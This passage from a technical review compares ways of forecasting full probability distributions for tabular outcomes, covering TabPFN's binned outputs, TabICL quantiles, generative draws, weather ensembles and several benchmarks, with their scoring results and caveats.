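| Body fat | 10 | 2.56 | 2.38 | 1.59 |
| Body fat | 20 | 3.38 | 2.77 | 1.62 |

On the two car datasets, doubling the number of bins removed more than half of the histogram's gain but hardly affected the smoothed versions. The body fat data was one of the study's rare cases where the histogram did best, because the covariates predict the outcome very closely and smoothing blurred real detail.

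#### TabPFN's grid

Prior Labs, the developer of TabPFN, makes TabPFN-3.5 the default version in its software. Its documentation describes a single output format for continuous outcomes, without distinguishing between versions. The network outputs a probability for each bin on a grid, and the density is constant within each bin. The software computes the quantiles and the mean from this histogram.

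The developers set the grid's bin borders before pretraining, at quantiles of standardised outcomes from synthetic data. Landsgesell and colleagues call the grid adaptive, but it adapts to a new table only by rescaling the borders to the mean and standard deviation of the outcomes. If one of the firm's 1,000 durations were mistyped as 500 weeks, the standard deviation would rise from 5.1 weeks to 16.2 and every bin would become about three times as wide.

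Other pretrained models use similar grids. Mitra-v2 from AutoGluon predicts probabilities for 1,000 bins, while its predecessor predicted only a single value. Alibaba's time-series model in *Baguan-TS* (2026) uses 5,000 equal bins between −10 and 10 standard deviations.

#### Why a pretrained histogram can look smooth

With the project's standard deviation of 5.1 weeks, each of the 5,000 bins would be about three and a half hours wide. An ordinary histogram of 1,000 projects would have about five projects per bin near the first peak, so its heights would typically be wrong by about 45%. A pretrained model can be much more accurate because it doesn't have to estimate each bin's height from only the projects inside it.

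TabPFNv2, for example, trained on about 130 million synthetic tables, according to *TabICLv2*. Training minimises the average log score over such tables. The forecast with the lowest expected score is an average over all the synthetic processes θ that could have produced the table D:

f(y|x, D) = ∫ f(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Here p(θ|D) is the probability of each process given the table. If the individual densities are smooth, so is their average. Narrow bumps in the individual densities largely average out when they are in different places. A network that approximates this average well will give similar heights to neighbouring bins, so joining the bin midpoints with lines is enough for a continuous plot.

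But the output format doesn't force neighbouring bins to have similar probabilities. The network learns this from synthetic tables, so smoothness is least certain for tables unlike them. A smooth histogram can also be wrong if the synthetic processes rarely produce distributions shaped like the true one.

### Forecasts made of random draws

Weather centres run their physical models many times from slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, runs 50 such forecasts alongside an unperturbed one. The results form an ensemble, which forecasters treat as samples from a predictive distribution.

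Neural networks can produce draws too. Chin and colleagues explain the underlying result, that for very general outcomes there is a function G with

Y = G(U, x)

where U is uniform random noise, independent of x. For a single continuous outcome, the quantile function Q(U|x) is one such function. A generative model learns some version of G, then produces draws by feeding in new noise. One method in their review trains the generator against a second network so that its simulated cases match the real ones. Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by x.

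Engression, which Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen proposed in 2023, trains the generator on a score that equals the CRPS when the outcome is one-dimensional. The CRPS hardly penalises narrow ripples in the density, so this training does little to remove them.

#### What draws can and cannot give directly

The mean, the quantiles and the probability of any event follow from averaging, sorting or counting the draws. With m draws X₁, …, X_m, the CRPS is

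(1/m) Σᵢ |Xᵢ − y| − (1/2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|

This is the exact score of the step function that the draws define. Even if the draws come from the true distribution, the expected score is 1 + 1/m times that of the true distribution itself. For the project, 10 draws give an expected CRPS of 3.06 instead of 2.78, and 50 draws give 2.84. Replacing m² with m(m − 1) in the formula removes this penalty, so forecasters can compare ensembles of different sizes fairly.

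Extreme quantiles need many draws. With 50, there is a 61% chance that none is above the true 99th percentile.

The log score needs a density, so the analyst has to smooth the draws first, and the result can depend heavily on the bandwidth. The five weighted durations from the forest example show this. Suppose the project takes 10.5 weeks:

| Standard deviation of each bump | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
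| no smoothing | infinite | 2.1 |
| 0.1 weeks | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| 1 week | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The choice of bandwidth changes the log score by 10 but leaves the CRPS almost unchanged. Chin and colleagues compare generative models with density estimators by the errors in the mean and standard deviation and by the Wasserstein distance, which for a single outcome is the average gap between two quantile functions. These measures can all be computed without a density, so they don't depend on a bandwidth, but they reveal little about bumps in the density.

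A user can take as many draws from a generative model as computing time allows, so a kernel density estimate can recover the model's density in fine detail. But that density may not be smooth. If the model turns a single uniform noise value u into an output G(u) that increases with u, the density at G(u) is 1/G′(u). Many networks are piecewise linear, and in this case their densities are step functions, no matter how many draws the user takes.

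Weather centres cannot simply take more draws, because each one requires a full run of the physical model. Ensembles also tend to be too narrow, so smoothing has to correct their spread. Gneiting, Adrian Raftery and colleagues published two common methods in 2005. One fits a normal curve whose mean and variance depend on the ensemble, which gives a smooth density with a single peak. The other corrects each member's bias and centres a bump on the corrected value, with weights and widths estimated from past forecasts. The resulting density can have two peaks if the ensemble splits into two groups.

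To compare many models in *ScoringBench*, Landsgesell and colleagues convert every forecast to a histogram. If a model doesn't produce one, they interpolate its CDF and measure how much it rises over each equal-width bin. They describe this as effectively a smoothing scheme.

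## How the estimators compare on data

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who were testing a method of their own. In March 2026, Izbicki and Rodrigues published a broader benchmark with no new method in it. They used 39 real datasets with 5 to 563 covariates, on subjects from house prices to robotics, and trained each method on subsamples of 50 to 20,000 cases. The 22 methods were:

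- pretrained: TabPFN-2.5, RealTabPFN-2.5 (the same network after further training on real tables) and TabICL
- parametric: normal, Student-t, lognormal and gamma regressions, with and without a ridge penalty on the coefficients
- quantile-based: boosted trees at 49 quantile levels
- series: FlexCode with random forests
- tree-based: two versions of BART with normal errors
- neural: a mixture density network, a spline flow and a classifier over bins

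LinCDE, kernel estimators and quantile regression forests are missing from this list. The six measures were the CDE loss, log score, CRPS, two calibration checks and computing time.

Izbicki and Rodrigues ran the pretrained models with default settings. For most of the flexible models they compared these with, they tried eight random configurations and kept the one with the best cross-validated CDE loss. A longer search might have helped the neural networks in particular.

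### Density accuracy

The table shows average ranks on the CDE loss. A method that was best on every dataset would have a rank of 1.

| | 50 cases | 1,000 cases | 20,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| TabICL | 7.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Best other method | 6.6 (Student-t with ridge) | 8.4 (spline flow) | 4.4 (spline flow) |
| Datasets on which a pretrained model was best | 32 of 39 (82%) | 36 of 39 (92%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |

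With 50 cases, a simple Student-t regression beat every flexible method except the two versions of TabPFN. With so little data, the benefit of assuming a fixed shape for the density can outweigh the harm.

The pretrained models' lead in rank shrank between 1,000 and 20,000 cases, which Izbicki and Rodrigues attribute to the other methods catching up as they get more data. But only 16 datasets were large enough for the comparison at 20,000 cases, so the datasets changed along with the sample size. On the six datasets they plot individually, the pretrained models' advantage generally grew with more data.

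On a medical imaging dataset with 384 covariates and 20,000 training cases, both versions of TabPFN ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, while TabICL ran and ranked first.

### Why TabICL ranks lower on density scores

TabICL outputs quantiles and TabPFN outputs a histogram, so the benchmark offers a natural test of whether the form of the forecast matters. TabICL's average rank depended heavily on the score:

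| Training cases | CRPS | CDE loss | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 20,000 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

At 20,000 cases, TabICL had the best CRPS rank of all methods, but on the log score it was behind the spline flow, at 3.9. Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest that this is because converting its quantiles to a density adds roughness, which hurts the CDE loss and log score but not the CRPS. They used 199 quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, and a grid of 200 points. TabPFN's conversion was gentler and joined the midpoints of its histogram bins with straight lines.

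Missing tails could also explain the pattern. Even if all 199 quantiles are exactly right, 1% of outcomes fall beyond them, and interpolation alone gives them zero density. For the project, these are durations below 7.6 weeks or above 24.5. If the software replaces zero with a tiny positive number, each such outcome might add 20 or more to the total log score, and together they might raise the average by at least 0.2. The CDE loss and CRPS would hardly change.

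#### Evidence from quasars

Valença, Nakazono and colleagues (2026) used the same conversion in *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts*. They trained on 121,626 quasars, which are very bright galactic nuclei powered by black holes, and tested on 13,538 others. Lower is better for all three scores.

| Method | CDE loss | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
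| TabPFN-2.5 | −2.56 | −0.19 | 0.188 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | −2.33 | −0.13 | 0.191 |
| TabICL | −2.27 | 0.09 | 0.192 |
| Spline flow | −2.59 | −0.18 | 0.206 |
| Deep mixture density network | −2.45 | −0.14 | 0.194 |
| FlexCode with boosted trees | −2.54 | 0.03 | 0.217 |

TabICL was within 3% of RealTabPFN on the CDE loss and within 1% on the CRPS, but its average log score was 0.22 worse. The published standard errors imply that the log scores of individual quasars had a standard deviation of about 2.8 for TabICL and 1.4 for RealTabPFN. An extra penalty of about 24 on 1% of the quasars would explain TabICL's larger spread and worsen its average by 0.24, close to the actual gap.

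FlexCode's densities can also be zero, and its results show the same pattern of a nearly optimal CDE loss, a poor log score and a wide spread of individual scores. This is circumstantial evidence that missing tails cause much of TabICL's deficit on the log score.

Valença and colleagues also recomputed the scores on only 100 of the 200 grid points. TabICL's log score changed by 0.005 and its CDE loss by 0.31, or about 13%. This is a weak test of roughness, because dropping points does not average out the ripples, but it shows that the CDE loss of a narrow density can depend on the grid. A different grid could even reverse the order of TabPFN and the spline flow on this score.

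#### What would test the explanation

Three experiments could separate the possible causes:

1. Reduce TabPFN's histogram to the same 199 quantiles and convert them back to a density. If its log score becomes as poor as TabICL's, the conversion is to blame. Any remaining difference comes from the models.
2. Smooth TabICL's densities, with a bandwidth chosen on held-out data. If roughness is the problem, both density scores should improve while the CRPS stays almost the same.
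3. Add tails beyond the outermost quantiles and change nothing else. If missing tails are the problem, the log score should improve much more than the CDE loss.

Two other conversions use all 999 of TabICL's quantiles. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the density constant between neighbouring quantiles. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) describes one that joins the quantiles with a monotone spline and adds generalized Pareto tails, a standard model for extreme values.

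A model that outputs a histogram can get better quantile scores than one that outputs quantiles. *TabPFN-3* (2026) introduces a newer TabPFN model that still outputs a histogram, and reports that it had a lower average pinball loss than TabICLv2, which outputs quantiles. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the output type.

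### An earlier comparison on wind gusts

Weather forecasters had already run a more controlled comparison. In 2022, Benedikt Schulz and Sebastian Lerch compared eight ways of correcting the German weather service's ensemble forecasts of wind gusts, using six years of data from 175 stations. Three of the methods were neural networks with similar designs but different outputs:

- the parameters of a logistic distribution, cut off at zero because gust speeds cannot be negative
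- a quantile function built from Bernstein polynomials
- a histogram

All eight methods gave calibrated forecasts. The three networks performed similarly and significantly outperformed the other five methods, which included quantile regression forests and isotonic distributional regression. Adding other weather variables to the gust forecasts as inputs brought large improvements. For this problem, the choice of inputs and model mattered more than the form of the output.

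The result may not carry over to forecasts with several peaks. A logistic distribution has only one peak, so its good performance suggests that forecast densities for gusts rarely need more than one. In addition, the main score was the CRPS, which is insensitive to bumps in a density.

A follow-up study, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles*, trained the same three kinds of network several times on each of twelve benchmark datasets and combined their forecasts. Averaging the networks' quantiles often worked better than averaging their densities. This fits the earlier argument for averaging quantiles when forecasts differ because of estimation error.

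### Calibration with more data

Izbicki and Rodrigues measured calibration by the largest gap, over all levels u, between u and the share of PIT values below it. With 50 training cases, the two versions of TabPFN were among the best calibrated, with average ranks of 4.4 to 4.6. With 5,000 or more cases, their ranks worsened to between 7 and 9, and the mixture density network was usually the best calibrated. The coverage of 90% intervals showed a similar trend.

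Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest that more data improves calibration more for a network trained on the dataset itself than for a pretrained network with fixed weights. But ranks don't show whether the calibration errors were large enough to matter. On the quasar data, the calibration gap was 0.015 for TabPFN and 0.024 and 0.042 for two mixture density networks, while perfectly calibrated forecasts would have a gap of about 0.007 by chance. TabPFN was therefore better calibrated than both networks on these data, the reverse of the benchmark's typical result.

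TabPFN still led on the CDE loss and log score. Both also penalise miscalibration, so its predictions must have distinguished between cases well enough to outweigh that penalty. Recalibration, which Izbicki and Rodrigues propose, is a plausible remedy because the miscalibration appears mainly in large datasets, where an analyst can hold out enough cases to estimate the correction accurately.

### Nearly discrete outcomes

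Across sample sizes, a method that was not pretrained came first on three to seven datasets. Izbicki and Rodrigues examine three such cases:

| Dataset | Training cases | Winner | Did the advantage last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50 | classifier over bins | no, gone by 500 cases |
| Video transcoding times | 50 | lognormal regression | no |
| Black Friday purchases | 20,000 | classifier over bins | yes, at the largest size tested |

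The digits take only a few values, and the purchase amounts cluster around certain values. The classifier could put narrow spikes of probability at those values, while TabPFN spread the probability more widely.

Density scores are a questionable measure in such cases. If a forecaster correctly puts all the probability in one bin of width w, the density there is 1/w and the CDE loss is

1/w − 2/w = −1/w

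Halving the bin width doubles the apparent quality of the forecast, although the forecaster knows nothing more about the digit, so the result depends partly on the resolution of the grid. Class probabilities suit a digit better than a density does, and the CRPS would be a fairer score for the purchase amounts.

### Redshifts with up to 500,000 galaxies

To test the methods on larger samples, Izbicki and Rodrigues used about 500,000 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and predicted redshift from brightness through five filters. They ran TabPFN on at most 50,000 galaxies and TabICL on at most 10,000. The other methods could use all of the data if they finished within an hour.

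With 50,000 galaxies, TabPFN reached a CDE loss of about −10.8. It did better than every other estimator on the CDE loss, log score and CRPS, including those trained on ten times as many galaxies. It took about 39 seconds on a graphics card. The spline flow, the strongest of the others, took about 19 minutes for 500,000 galaxies on an ordinary processor, so the times are not directly comparable.

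The advantage was smaller in the quasar study. With the same 121,626 training cases, TabPFN and the spline flow were statistically tied on the CDE loss and log score, although TabPFN had a clearly better CRPS. TabPFN's running time rose from about 14 minutes with 50,000 quasars to 76 minutes with the full set. This running time recurs with every new batch of forecasts because the network has to process the training table again.

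The quasars whose redshifts astronomers need to predict are usually fainter than those with known redshifts. Valença and colleagues therefore gave more weight to test quasars that resembled the fainter population. With moderate weights, TabPFN had the best average CDE loss and log score. The coverage of FlexCode's 90% intervals fell from 88% to 84% with moderate weights and to 79% with full weights, though the last figure comes from an effective sample of only 216 quasars.

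### ScoringBench

The October 2026 version of *ScoringBench*, by Landsgesell and colleagues, covers 101 datasets and 51 models, with at most 2,400 training cases per run. The table gives average ranks for some of the models.

| Model | Native output | CRPS | 90% interval score | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExaOneTabular | quantiles | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | histogram | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
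| TabICLv2 | quantiles | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | histogram | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| FlexCode with random forests | density | 39.6 | 43.6 | 42.4 |
| NGBoost with a normal family | density | 39.8 | 36.7 | 37.9 |
| Mixture density network | density | 41.3 | 37.7 | 42.2 |
| Spline flow | density | 44.9 | 44.3 | 44.5 |

The two models with the best CRPS scored almost the same, although one outputs quantiles and the other a histogram. The models that output a smooth density directly did much worse, but they had no pretraining, so their ranks are weak evidence about whether smooth densities help.

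The gaps in rank make the differences between methods look larger than they are, because 20 of the 51 models are versions of RealTabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned on different scores. A method that always loses to these 20 can rank no higher than 21st. Landsgesell and colleagues classify the differences among the leading models as negligible in size. They also note that the cap on training cases may slightly favour pretrained models, although the rankings were similar with caps between 1,000 and 8,000 cases in total.

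Some estimators' ranks depend on the score. TabPFN-2.6 ranked about five places higher on squared error than on CRPS. FlexCode was slightly ahead of the mixture density network on CRPS but six places behind it on the interval score, which is more sensitive to errors in the tails. Turning TabICLv2's predictions into conformal predictive distributions guaranteed average coverage but worsened its CRPS rank from 14.1 to 32.0.

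#### What a common histogram does to a smooth density

Landsgesell and colleagues compute the CRPS from each model's native forecast, but compute the density scores of smooth forecasts after binning, which replaces the density in each bin with its average. If the bins have a width w and are narrow compared with the peaks, this raises the expected log score of a correct smooth density f by about

(w²/24) ∫ f′(y)² / f(y) dy

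For the project, the integral is about 0.7, so the loss would be about 0.03 with one-week bins and about 0.0003 with bins of a tenth of a week. A smooth density therefore loses almost nothing when binned, unless its peaks are narrow compared with the bins.

A bumpy density can gain much more. In the earlier example of a collapsed mixture component, a spike one minute wide made the density at 10 weeks 18 times too high. In a bin a tenth of a week wide, the same spike would raise the density by only about 4%. The common format makes density scores easier to compare, but it removes some of the defects that a user would see in the model's own density. A good density score in *ScoringBench* therefore does not show that the model's own density is smooth.

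### Summary of the estimator families

The table describes each family's native output, before any conversion or extra smoothing.

| Family | Native output | Smooth in y? | Several modes? | Point masses? | Data and computing needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric regression, including NGBoost | density | yes, for most distributions | only if the distribution allows them | only if the distribution includes them | works with few cases; cheap |
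| Mixture density networks | density | yes, but spikes can form | yes | no; repeated values cause spikes | moderate data; needs tuning |
| Spline flows | density | continuous, with corners | yes | no | large samples; slow training |
| Transformation models with smooth bases | density | yes | yes | not in the basic form | moderate data |
| Kernel estimators | density | yes, with bell-shaped kernels | yes | no; they blur them | few relevant covariates |
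| LinCDE | density | yes | yes | no | moderate data; needs tuning |
| FlexCode | density | corners where it is cut off at zero | yes, sometimes false ones | no | one regression per function |
| Quantile regression and boosting | quantiles | no | with enough levels | yes | cheap for a few levels |
| Distribution regression | CDF at chosen thresholds | no | with enough thresholds | yes | one binary regression per threshold |
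| Forests and isotonic regression | step CDF | no | yes | yes | moderate data; no bandwidth |
| Classifiers over bins | histogram | no | yes | yes, in a separate bin | enough cases per bin |
| TabPFN | histogram | steps, often nearly smooth | yes | approximately, in narrow bins | works with few cases; large tables need a graphics card with ample memory |
| TabICL | quantiles | no; depends on the conversion | in principle | as repeated quantiles | no training; handled one table too large for TabPFN |
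| Generative models and weather ensembles | random draws | no | yes | yes, if draws can repeat a value | many draws for tails; costly for weather models |
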